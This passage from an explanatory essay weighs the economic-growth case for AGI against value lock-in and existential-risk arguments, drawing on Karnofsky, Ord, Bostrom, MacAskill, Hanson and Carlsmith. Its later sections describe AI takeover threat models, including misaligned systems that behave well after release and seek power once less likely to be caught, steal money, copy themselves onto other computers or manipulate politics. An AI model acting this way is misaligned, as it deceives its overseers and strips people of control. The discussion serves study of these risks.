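times its present size. For the number of atoms in the galaxy, Karnofsky takes a high estimate of the galaxy's mass and divides it by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind. The result is about 5 × 10^69. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's. Bringing in atoms from other galaxies would not help, because nothing can travel faster than light and 8,200 years is too short a time to leave the Milky Way and come back with them.

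Faster growth reaches the same limit sooner. If the limit is 10^70 times present output, the time to reach it is as follows:

| Growth | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | about 8,100 years |
| 30% a year | about 610 years |
| Output doubles every year | about 230 years |
| Output doubles every month | about 19 years |

People can create more value without using more matter, as when a composer writes a better song. Karnofsky tests how far this could go in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. A whole year of such seconds would be worth about 3 × 10^7 times present annual output. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having a year like that, the total would be about 3 × 10^77 times present output, which 2% annual growth would reach in about 9,000 years.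 (Karnofsky's figure is 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be 20 billion times more valuable than that.

Karnofsky argues that a growth rate only a couple of centuries old gives little reason to expect such a future, though he does not claim to have proved it impossible. He also assumes that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever makes output valuable. Trammell's examples make it easy to imagine measured output and real value diverging, so the calculation is best understood as a limit on value.

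Karnofsky therefore expects that within about ten thousand years, growth will fade away, explode until it reaches its limits, or be ended by a catastrophe. If AGI causes the explosion, humanity will reach those limits much sooner, but AGI would not raise them, because they come from physics.

### The value of arriving sooner

A speed-up means reaching the same future sooner, while a trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is. Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), suggested picturing humanity as a point moving through a space whose dimensions might include technology, cooperation and wisdom. A speed-up moves the point faster along the same path, while a trajectory change puts it on a different path.

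Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, uses a graph of how much value humanity produces each year, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. If humanity reaches every stage d years sooner, the curve shifts to the left. It loses a strip at the start, d years wide and as high as the present value per year, v_now. If humanity's end date stays the same, it gains a strip at the other end, equally wide and as high as the final value per year, v_end. Everything in between is the same area in a different place, so

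gain ≈ (v_end − v_now) × d

The length of the future does not appear in this formula, but it does when Ord considers other kinds of change. In the following table, T is the number of years humanity has left and v_avg is the average value per year over that time.

| Change | Gain in total value |
|---|---|
| Reach every stage d years sooner | (v_end − v_now) × d |
| Make every year better by a fixed amount a | a × T |
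| Make every year better by a fraction f | f × v_avg × T |
| Raise humanity's chance of survival by a fraction f | f × v_avg × T |

In the last row, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% makes f equal to 0.0125.

Suppose humanity will reach a plateau and stay there until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years. Suppose also that each year on the plateau is worth one unit, and that the years before it are too few and too poor to matter. The future is then worth a billion units. Reaching the plateau 100 years sooner adds 100 units, or one ten-millionth of the total. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten million, or 0.00001 percentage points, adds the same amount on average. Cutting it by one percentage point adds 100,000 times as much.

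The forecasts of AI-driven progress look small on this scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse predict a century of progress in a decade, which would put humanity 90 years ahead. Even the full difference between 2% and 30% growth in the earlier table, about 7,500 years, is worth no more than cutting extinction risk by 0.00075 percentage points. Karnofsky similarly notes that if humanity spread through the galaxy 100,000 years from now instead of this century, the difference on his timeline of the galaxy would be less than a pixel.

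Ord also considers a permanently faster pace, at which people always do in 100 years what would have taken 101. Confusingly, he calls this a "speed-up" and uses "advancement" for a one-off gain of time. The value of a faster pace can grow with the length of the future, but only if the final years are better than the average year. If progress levels off into a long plateau, the final years are hardly better than average, so a faster pace only gets people to the plateau sooner.

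These results depend on several assumptions, the most important being that value reaches a plateau. Ord points out that if value rose exponentially until the very end, moving everything forward would make every future year better by the same proportion, and speed could matter as much as survival. He doubts that value could grow this way for very long. As a more realistic alternative to a plateau, he suggests that value might grow with the cube of time, as humanity spreads through space in all directions. Arriving d years sooner would then add a fraction 4d/T of the total, so a 100-year advance would add only four ten-millionths, compared with one ten-millionth under a plateau.

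The length of the future also matters, as does the decision to count future welfare equally. If humanity were going to last only 10,000 years, a head start of 100 years would add 1%. If people gave each year's welfare 1% less weight than the previous year's, reaching the plateau a century sooner would make it worth 2.7 times as much to them. Ord rejects this kind of discounting, as most moral philosophers do. He adds that in experiments people are roughly indifferent to when a benefit comes if it goes to somebody else.

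### "Astronomical Waste"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), from a starting point that seems to favour speed. Stars are burning now, and their energy goes to waste because nobody is there to use it. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If 10 billion people could live around each one, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. Bostrom divides this number by the seconds in a century and finds that each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

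Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who wants to maximise total welfare should put safety first, even though bringing the date of settlement forward would also be enormously valuable. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change that date by perhaps a few decades. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The arithmetic is the same as in the plateau example, since 1% of a billion years is 10 million years. The number of lives per second does not affect the comparison, because a larger number raises the value of speed and of safety by the same factor.

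According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers often use Bostrom's phrase for the loss that extinction would cause. Bostrom used it for the loss caused by delay, which he judged to be much smaller.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on counting people who might never exist. On a "person-affecting" view, which gives weight mainly to people who are alive now or will exist anyway, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short. In 2003 it would have taken an average of about 40 years from each of six billion people, a terrible loss but one Bostrom considers comparable in scale to world poverty or disease. Speed also matters more on this view, because if advanced technology could halt ageing, people who died before it arrived would miss enormously long lives. Somebody who holds the view has to weigh deaths from old age against the risk that everyone dies in a catastrophe.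 People who agree about the growth rate and the risks can therefore still disagree about how fast to develop AGI, because they disagree about whose lives count.

### When progress brings the end closer

So far humanity's end date has stayed fixed. Ord examines the alternative in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). Suppose the present year is worth 1 unit, value rises over time, and the last year is worth 100. Moving all progress forward by one year then has two possible results:

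- If the end date is fixed, humanity skips a year worth 1 and gains an extra year worth about 100, for a net gain of about 99.
- If the end also comes a year sooner, humanity skips a year worth 1 and gains nothing, for a net loss of 1.

In the second case, people reach each improvement sooner but have one year less in total. The loss is small, but it means faster progress does no lasting good in itself.

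Which case applies depends on how humanity ends. The timing of an asteroid, a supervolcano or the death of the sun would not depend on the pace of progress. Faster progress would bring forward a nuclear war, the exhaustion of resources or the discovery of a technology that inevitably destroyed its inventors. Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he is not arguing against progress. He criticises economists for hardly ever asking the question. Many of their models run for an infinite time, so they have no final year and there is always more future to bring forward.

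Historians have shown in detail that progress has made lives longer and richer. That record doesn't establish whether progress is good overall, because it would look the same if progress had also been shortening humanity's future. Ord's calculation, however, is a simple comparison of two definite histories. The result could change if a year's advance also let humanity avoid a year's worth of danger, or if some kinds of progress moved ahead of others.

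### Compound growth and the danger of stagnation

In *The Case for the Longer Term*, the economist Tyler Cowen also refuses to discount future welfare, yet he makes sustainable growth one of his two highest priorities, along with human rights, mainly because growth compounds. If the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans. A country that grows two points faster each year will be about three times as rich after 55.5 years as it would otherwise have been. Cowen's idea of wealth is broader than GDP and includes leisure and a healthy environment. He also thinks that richer societies are more creative and more tolerant.

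Whether Cowen's argument extends to the very long term depends on the limit to growth. Suppose two countries both stop growing when they are 1,000 times richer than today, but one gets there at 2% a year and the other at 4%:

| Year | Income at 2% growth | Income at 4% growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 56 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 177 | 33 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 349 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The faster country is far better off for about three centuries, and anyone living then would have good reason to care, but after that the difference disappears. Compounding is therefore a very strong reason to value growth on a scale of decades or centuries, and a much weaker one on a scale of a million years.

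Cowen has an answer that doesn't rely on the growth rate. He thinks the best thing people can do for the distant future is to build good institutions and norms, which would be useful whatever happens. If these last, they are trajectory changes. He admits that the weakest point of his argument is the possibility that they, like every other improvement, will eventually be undone.

A more direct reply is that not every path leads to the same plateau, because humanity might never reach it without AGI. Some longtermists argue that a civilisation that kept today's standard of living for 100,000 years and then died out in a natural disaster would have lost nearly as much as one that destroyed itself this century. If they are right, permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

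The equation for ideas in the previous section shows how stagnation could happen. Suppose the number of researchers stops growing, technology now improves by 1% a year, and λ and β are 1 and 3, which agrees with Bloom's estimate. After t years the level of technology, starting from 1, is

A = (1 + 0.03 × t)^(1/3)

Technology would become ten times better after about 33,000 years and 100 times better after about 33 million. A thousandfold improvement would take 33 billion years, but the Earth will be habitable for only about one billion more. An equation based on recent decades isn't reliable over such long periods, and a somewhat lower β would make these times much shorter. The population might also start to grow again. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt that slow progress will eventually achieve everything possible. AIs that do research would remove the shortage of researchers that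 causes the problem.

If there is even a 1% chance that humanity would remain far below the plateau without AGI, then having AGI adds about 1% to the expected value of the future, before counting its dangers. In the billion-year example, this is 100,000 times the value of arriving a century sooner. The growth argument is strongest here because AGI would change where humanity ends up as well as when it arrives. But the benefit comes from developing AGI eventually, so waiting 50 years would lose it only if the wait made AGI less likely ever to arrive. Ord's objection to speed is compatible with this argument, since he accepts that progress may be better than stasis and worth protecting if it is fragile.

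### Importance and influence

Someone in Britain in 1750 who foresaw the industrial revolution would have been right to expect an enormous change in human life. It is much less clear that she could have changed its long-run effects. She might have helped an inventor build a better steam engine a few years early, but if others would soon have built it anyway, today's world would be much the same without her help.

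Growth rates are evidence of an event's importance, meaning the difference it made to the world. They provide little evidence of how much influence anyone alive at the time could have had over how it turned out.

Ord finds that past accelerations differ in whether they would have happened anyway. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so it was probably bound to happen, and anyone who hastened it only brought it forward. Scholars still debate whether the industrial revolution would have happened at all if it had not started as it did. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, so its inventors may have changed history more than the first farmers did. On Kokotajlo's account of European conquest, it was still uncertain in the year 1000 which cultures would come to dominate the world, but largely settled by 1700. People in those centuries may have had more influence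 over that outcome than people in the industrial age, when growth was much faster.

Karnofsky claims that the present century is influential as well as important, because he thinks people now have a chance to affect how the transition to advanced AI goes. Fast growth partly supports this claim, since it brings many inventions within a short time, and some of them may force the kind of hard-to-reverse decisions that MacAskill and Moorhouse list. But a decision influences the distant future only if its effects last and nobody would have made the same choice later. Ord thinks many proposed improvements fail this test, because later generations would have made them anyway. He thinks preventing an existential catastrophe passes more easily, because the loss would by definition be permanent. Adopting better values could also pass, if people do so before a value lock-in.

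## How lasting values turn rapid change into long-term importance

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that AGI could give rapid change at least one lasting effect, by settling which values govern the world. His case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI could bring very rapid technological progress.
2. AGI agents are software, so their owners can copy them exactly and they need never die.
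3. Rapid progress could let one group gain decisive power over everyone else.
4. That group could use undying AGI agents to keep its values in force, with no rival left to displace them.
5. What people do around the time AGI arrives could therefore shape the whole future.

Hanson quotes the supporting passages in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. MacAskill describes three ways people could carry their values forward. They could train agents that share their goals, write the goals directly into a system, or "upload" themselves by running copies of their minds on computers. He cites the East India Company, a private firm that in effect ruled large parts of India, as a precedent for the seizure of power. He thinks conquest may well be the most likely way for one set of values to take over.

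Values have lasted a long time before. According to *Short summary of What We Owe The Future*, an unofficial digest of the book, Confucianism was fairly obscure until it gained influence under China's Han dynasty, then stayed influential for over a thousand years. But each generation of Confucians had to teach the next and could reinterpret what it had learned, whereas an AGI that held the original values would not need successors to preserve them.

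### What speed and durability each contribute

Suppose that AGI makes growth explosive, but AI systems are no better than people at keeping to their makers' values, and many countries go on competing. New technology has often changed what people value. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of farming, which led people to live in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy. The printing press later helped Protestantism spread. If technology advanced ten times faster, a regime might face a century's worth of such changes in a decade. People in 2100 would be enormously rich, but whoever held power in 2050 might have little influence over what anyone valued in 2200. Faster technological change alone seems to make values less durable, at least until there is little left to invent.

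Now suppose instead that growth stays at 2% a year, but any country can build AGI that remains faithful to a constitution indefinitely. Each country could protect its values from its own citizens' changes of mind, but not from a stronger neighbour. Finnveden and colleagues mention that Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

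A slow-growing world might still reach lock-in eventually, through conquest or agreement. If the chance of entering a permanently stable state were 0.1% a year, the world would have a 63% chance of entering one within a thousand years and would almost certainly do so within ten thousand. But the outcome would depend on events long after AGI's arrival. A stable institution also doesn't need growth to survive. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about societies that last for millions of years on Earth, because such a society could stop changing altogether.

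So the long-term importance comes from durability, while speed affects how soon lock-in happens and who controls it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one. This requires growth that accelerates. If two countries both grow at a steady 30% a year and one is a year ahead, it stays 30% richer and never pulls further away. But suppose that output follows the simplest accelerating curve, heading for infinity in year 10 for the leader and in year 11 for the follower:

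| Years elapsed | Leader's output relative to follower's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 1.2 times |
| 9 | 2 times |
| 9.9 | 11 times |

Actual growth would level off before reaching infinity, and the follower might copy or steal the leader's technology. Still, acceleration makes it much easier for one country to gain control before the others catch up.

Speed would also give leaders a reason to seek stability. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if AI also sped up wars and shifts of power, people could see several political upheavals in a single year. Rulers who only wanted to stay safe for the rest of their lives might have to build institutions far more stable than any that exist today. Making those institutions last much longer might then take little extra effort.

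### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill uses three measures to judge how much an event matters in the long run. Significance is how much better or worse the resulting state of affairs makes the world at any one time. Persistence is how long that state of affairs lasts. Contingency is how far it depends on particular actions, rather than being something that would have happened anyway.

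One of MacAskill's examples is the glyptodont, a giant relative of the armadillo that people hunted to extinction about 12,000 years ago. The extinction is extremely persistent, because the glyptodont will be absent until the end of the universe. MacAskill guesses that its contingency is low, because if those hunters had spared the last glyptodonts, others would probably have killed them later. The novel *Jane Eyre*, by contrast, is highly contingent, because if Charlotte Brontë hadn't written it, nobody else would have.

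MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, turn these ideas into a formula. Let T be how long some feature of the world lasts if an event happens. Let ΔT be the extra time that the event adds and ΔV the extra value. Then:

- significance = ΔV ÷ ΔT
- persistence = T
- contingency = ΔT ÷ T

The three multiply to give ΔV. When the outcome is uncertain, expected values replace V and T. The formula is most intuitive when the event mainly changes how long something lasts.

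The earlier example of a billion-year plateau worth one unit a year can be applied to AGI. Suppose that in one case AGI brings the plateau forward by a century, and in another it establishes a set of values that makes each year better by a tenth of a unit.

| Effect of what people do about AGI | Significance | Persistence (years) | Contingency | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plateau arrives 100 years sooner | 1 | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
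| Better values last 10,000 years | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Better values last a billion years | 0.1 | 1 billion | 1 | 100 million |
| The same, but 90% likely to have won anyway | 0.1 | 1 billion | 0.1 | 10 million |

The speed-up scores very low on contingency, because humanity would have had almost all of those billion years on the plateau anyway. In this example, locking in better values is worth a million times as much as the speed-up if nobody else would have done it, and 100,000 times as much if somebody else very probably would have. Locking in worse values would do damage on the same scale. The result comes mostly from persistence, so the argument depends on having good reason to believe an institution could last that long.

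### How an institution could keep its values

Finnveden and colleagues count values as locked in if powerful actors are very unlikely to adopt any others for at least millions of years. By this definition, a ruler's values can be locked in even if the ruler could change them at any time.

To lock in its values, an institution first has to record them. Writing is a poor way to do this, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. The institution could instead store something able to answer new questions, such as emulations of its founders' brains or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with them.

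Computers can preserve that record almost perfectly by keeping several copies. Suppose each copy of a single binary digit (a 0 or a 1) has a 1% chance of being wrong by the end of a year, and the institution then resets all of the copies to match the majority:

| Number of copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 11 | about 1 in 2 billion |

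A mind contains a vast number of digits, but every extra pair of copies cuts the error rate nearly thirtyfold, and modern error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread them around the world and eventually into space. It could protect its computations similarly, by running each step on several machines and using the most common answer.

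Perfect storage does not stop an AI from changing its goals. To act competently it has to learn, and what it learns might alter what it wants, as often happens with people. Finnveden and colleagues therefore design the institution so that its values survive even if individual AIs drift:

- For important decisions, the institution starts up fresh copies of the original AI and gives them the evidence in different orders. If their verdicts depend on the order, something has gone wrong.
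- It often resets AIs that do routine work to a well-tested state.
- AIs that need long experience, such as researchers, work under copies that have spent much less time on the subject and must approve each new design.
- Testers run AIs through simulated crises and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

MacAskill compares consulting the fresh copies to the Supreme Court summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution meant.

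If some arguments reliably changed its AIs' minds, a determined institution could keep the AIs away from those arguments or stop philosophical research altogether. Either step would let even an incoherent set of values survive, though Finnveden and colleagues hope few institutions would do so.

All of this assumes that developers can align AI with a chosen goal. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only a relatively easy version of that problem. Aligning AI of about human ability would be enough, and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive safety methods because it would have no competitors to keep up with.

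The institution would then have to defend itself. A large asteroid or volcanic eruption threatens civilisation mainly by filling the air with dust and killing crops, and AI systems with nuclear power would not need crops. To prevent rebellion, the institution could in principle assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, a computer with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, so watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 7% of 2022 output, and economic growth would reduce that share further, making the institution's durability easier to pay for. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that such close surveillance would be necessary, since the institution might only have to stop people from building powerful weapons or settling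 space beyond its reach.

They are confident about storage and defence but less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every source of change. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

They claim that lock-in would be feasible, but say little about how likely it is. They do not claim that it would be possible as soon as AGI exists, or that anyone would choose it. Most people might refuse to create an institution they could never change, or might come to similar values after enough thought. If every institution that took philosophy seriously ended up with the same values, only those that refused to reflect could lock in different ones.

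### Hanson's objections

Hanson thinks that MacAskill gives immortality too much weight. Immortal beings can compete with one another indefinitely, and he notes that biologists until recently believed that individual bacteria were immortal. A long life doesn't keep values stable either. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members by centuries while their values change greatly. Software doesn't die, but it stops working properly as the systems around it change.

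He is right about this, and the later work no longer relies on immortality alone. Finnveden and colleagues themselves report supporting evidence from Anders Sandberg, whose analysis suggests that without ageing the average dictator would hold power for only four years longer. Rivals, rebels and new ideas would still bring dictators down, so a lasting regime would need a defence against all three.

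Hanson's examples are less convincing as evidence that the full set of defences would fail. A firm changes partly because its founders leave and their successors want different things. It can't bring back the founders as they were on the first day to check every major decision. Software decays because programmers alter it and its surroundings change, whereas a dominant institution could control both. However, an AGI's values could still drift as it learns. Hanson doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning leaves untouched, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that it might not.

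Learning less is the surest defence against drift, but it would be dangerous for an institution with rivals. A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asks what would happen if several undying institutions with conflicting values fought one another. Natural selection might continue among them, favouring whichever values helped their holders to win. Finnveden and colleagues' partial reply is that if AIs can pursue any goal equally well, the choice of goal gives no advantage, and an institution could improve its methods without changing its values. This reply might fail if some values inherently put their holders at a disadvantage, for instance by forbidding useful technologies or requiring most resources to go to temples.

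Hanson's most important objection is about the seizure of power. He thinks the only scenario in MacAskill's book that could produce a permanent world ruler is Bostrom's, in which a single AI rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity. Hanson has long been sceptical of such a sudden takeoff, which he calls "foom".

Lock-in could happen through broad agreement among the major powers, which is all that Finnveden and colleagues assume. Governments that distrust each other might reach such an agreement by jointly designing AIs to enforce a compromise. An institution that locks in values could also become stable gradually. Leaders who have secured power for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity."

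A regime with a constant 1% chance of falling each year would have an even chance of lasting 69 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be below about one in 1.4 million. But if each period of security is twice as long as the one before, a million years takes only 17 periods. A regime with a 90% chance of surviving each period has a 17% chance of surviving them all, and one with a 99% chance has an 84% chance. The early periods are probably the hardest, since the regime would still have rivals and imperfect technology.

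Forethought's essay also describes lock-in without a single ruler. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, many groups could each keep what they had indefinitely. MacAskill thinks this could happen once people settle other stars. Whoever claimed a star system first might hold it for good, so the rules for the first claims would matter permanently. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, though collecting that energy would be an enormous project.

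Hanson's point about sudden takeovers therefore does not rule out lock-in, but it remains a serious objection to the claim that the next few decades will decide the future. MacAskill's argument for lock-in this century relies heavily on an intelligence explosion, which he gives a more than one-in-three chance of starting within ten years. If AI progress is gradual and widely shared, powerful countries will have more time to respond to each other, and lock-in may be centuries away.

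Hanson also expects any civilisation that starts on Earth to meet aliens in roughly a billion years, so no power could rule forever. Finnveden and colleagues make the same exception. But the table above is based on a lock-in of one billion years, so the objection does not reduce the stakes much.

MacAskill would like humanity to spend a long time reflecting on its values before it does anything irreversible, and he accepts that this might require some central power to limit competition in the meantime. Hanson's last worry is that a body strong enough to do this could itself impose its values permanently, a danger he says MacAskill ignores. In the 2025 essay, MacAskill does treat concentrated power as a major danger, warning that the people most likely to become dictators are also unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists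 every kind of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes. Hanson's worry still applies because neither proposal explains how to ensure that the institution would keep responding to voters.

### Lock-in without extinction or misaligned AI

Values can become locked in without anyone dying or any AI malfunctioning. In the scenarios above, the AIs do exactly what their owners want. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had been able to train an AI that closely imitated him, then fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. If developers never solve alignment, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to eventually rule the world, which would be a different kind of catastrophe. Solving alignment would prevent that, but it would also give dictators AIs that obey them more reliably.

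People living under a lock-in might not object to it. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose preferences somebody has chosen, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A ruler who could create a loyal population would not need to spy on it. A free society could also lock in its values if parents and companies all gave new minds the moral views of their own time. Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress also depends on each generation's freedom to disagree with the last, it could stop without anyone seizing power.

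Only a bad enough lock-in, such as permanent rule by a sadist, counts as an existential catastrophe. Permanent respect for basic human rights might be a great achievement, and Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary to stop worse values from taking over later. Many possible lock-ins fall in between. If a set of values made every future year 30% worse than it could have been, most of humanity's potential would survive, but the expected loss would be as large as from a 30% chance of extinction, assuming a future after extinction is worth nothing.

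MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, use such cases to argue against Bostrom's advice that people who want to improve the long-term future should concentrate on preventing existential catastrophes. They reject the assumption that almost every future will be either close to the best possible or close to worthless. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives an illustration with numbers close to his own views. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century without an existential catastrophe, and a future in which it survives is worth 10% of the best feasible one:

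| Change | Calculation | Gain, as a share of the best feasible future |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all risk of existential catastrophe | 20% × 10% | 2% |
| Make every surviving future as good as possible | 80% × 90% | 72% |

The possible gain from better futures is 36 times as large as the possible gain from survival. MacAskill admits it may also be much harder to achieve, and he does not claim it should take priority over survival.

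In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that human extinction might not leave our part of the universe empty, which challenges the common reply that extinction is special because it is certainly permanent while the effects of everything else fade. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species on Earth would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the odds that aliens would settle the region at about even. If both chances are one half, the chance that somebody would replace humanity is three in four. If the replacements did as well as humans on average, preventing extinction would be worth only a quarter as much as it first appears. Anyone who thinks they would do worse is predicting which values would govern the distant future.

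## How the catastrophe argument differs from the growth argument

The catastrophe argument and the growth argument both assume that developers will build very capable AI, which is partly why many people accept both. Their other premises differ, so someone can think AI could wipe out humanity without expecting faster economic growth, or expect 30% growth without thinking AI is dangerous.

### Carlsmith's six premises

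*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the catastrophe argument into six premises about the years up to 2070. Carlsmith hoped this would let readers who disagreed say exactly where.

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people.

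He worries about them because power is useful for almost any goal, so a system whose goals differ from what its developers intended might try to gain and keep power. A power-seeking AI system would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike a wrecked nuclear reactor, which spreads contamination but doesn't resist cleanup.

| By 2070 | Probability if everything above it is true | Running total |
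|---|---|---|
| Developers can build APS systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
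| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying all six gives the chance that the whole chain comes true, about 5%.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that safe systems won't be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. He expects developers' tests to reveal many dangerous tendencies unless a system deliberately hides them. But competition might tempt some developers to release a system they know is risky.

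A trillion dollars is roughly six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, so damage on that scale would still leave humanity far from losing control. People would probably respond with product recalls, laws and treaties. Carlsmith mentions that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power. He also describes how the response could fail. AI might improve too quickly for anyone to learn from early accidents. If safe systems cost more or did less, careful developers would fall behind careless ones. Some misaligned systems might also behave well for years after release and seek power only once they were less likely to be caught.

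The final premise is the value judgment that humanity's loss of power would be a catastrophe. It might not be one if the AI systems that took over went on to create a wonderful future. Some people hope that all sufficiently intelligent minds will end up with the same good goals. Carlsmith doubts this, noting that a program designed to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent.

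Small changes in these probabilities make a large difference to the total. If the first five were each about 15% higher, so that 40% became 46% and 65% became 75%, the total would double to about 10%. Using high-end figures throughout, Carlsmith gets about 40%. He warns that people rarely give any premise a probability close to 100%, so dividing an argument into more steps tends to produce a lower answer. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

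In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. When he moved to Anthropic in 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That probability has no end date and may include other kinds of catastrophe, so it is not simply an update of the 2070 estimate.

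### Misuse by people

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out catastrophes that people cause with the help of AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives cyberattacks and new biological weapons as the usual examples. A small group might also use AI to seize power permanently.

A catastrophe of this kind requires four things: AI gives some people a new ability to do enormous harm, at least one of them uses it, everyone else's defences fail, and humanity never recovers. The AI does not have to be misaligned, because a system that obeyed its user perfectly would also obey somebody planning mass murder. Developers can train AI to refuse such requests, but an attacker might steal a copy and remove the safeguards.

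Misuse is a separate route to catastrophe, and each additional route raises the total probability, even though each additional premise within a route lowers the probability of that route. If misuse had a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, independently of Carlsmith's 5%, the chance of at least one of the two would be almost 10%. A critic who finds a false premise in Carlsmith's chain has therefore answered only part of the catastrophe argument.

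### The premises side by side

| Premise | Does explosive growth require it? | Does existential catastrophe require it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is very capable | Yes | Yes |
| Businesses use it throughout the economy | Yes | Usually not |
| No bottleneck holds back output | Yes | Usually not |
| AI is misaligned, or people misuse it | No | Usually |
| Attempts to correct the problem fail | No | Yes |
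| The result is permanent | No | Yes |

The two arguments depend on slightly different capabilities. To automate an economy, AI must do a very wide range of work well, including cleaning, driving and building. An APS system has to excel only at some of the tasks that bring power and could be useless at other tasks. AGI would be capable of most of the work in the growth argument and of the tasks that worry Carlsmith.

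The two arguments also differ in how many AI systems have to be in use. Ten thousand copies of an AI could hardly transform a world economy that employs billions of people, but they might be enough to attack it. The catastrophe argument also requires a permanent outcome, which the growth argument does not. Growth of 30% a year for a decade would be explosive even if it then stopped, but if a government lost control of its AI for a decade and then regained it, that would not be an existential catastrophe.

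The two arguments also reach different kinds of conclusions. Fast growth could turn out well or badly, but an existential catastrophe is bad by definition, so anyone who accepts the catastrophe argument has a reason to want to prevent it. Carlsmith recalls that researchers at Open Philanthropy summarized the hypotheses they were investigating as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Davidson's report on explosive growth came under "big", and Carlsmith's own work on power-seeking came under "bad".

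### Testing the difference on four cases

If the arguments really are separate, it should be possible to describe worlds in which one conclusion is true and the other false.

| Case | Very fast growth? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes control before output rises | No | Yes |
| Automation is safe and output grows by 30% a year | Yes | No |
| Attackers use AI to start a pandemic from which humanity never recovers, in an economy growing by 3% | No | Yes |
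| Economic competition gradually removes people from control | Probably | Yes |

Kokotajlo warned that the point of no return might come while growth still looked normal, with AI taking over before output rises. Carlsmith lists ways an AI system could gain power without first making the world richer. It could steal money, break into other computers to run more copies of itself, pay people to work for it or manipulate political debates. He also lists obstacles, such as the billions of dollars needed to build an advanced chip factory and the difficulty of hiding large projects. In an economy that still relied on human workers, a hostile AI would also need people to run its power stations and repair its machines. A takeover at this stage is possible, but it would probably be harder than in an already automated world.

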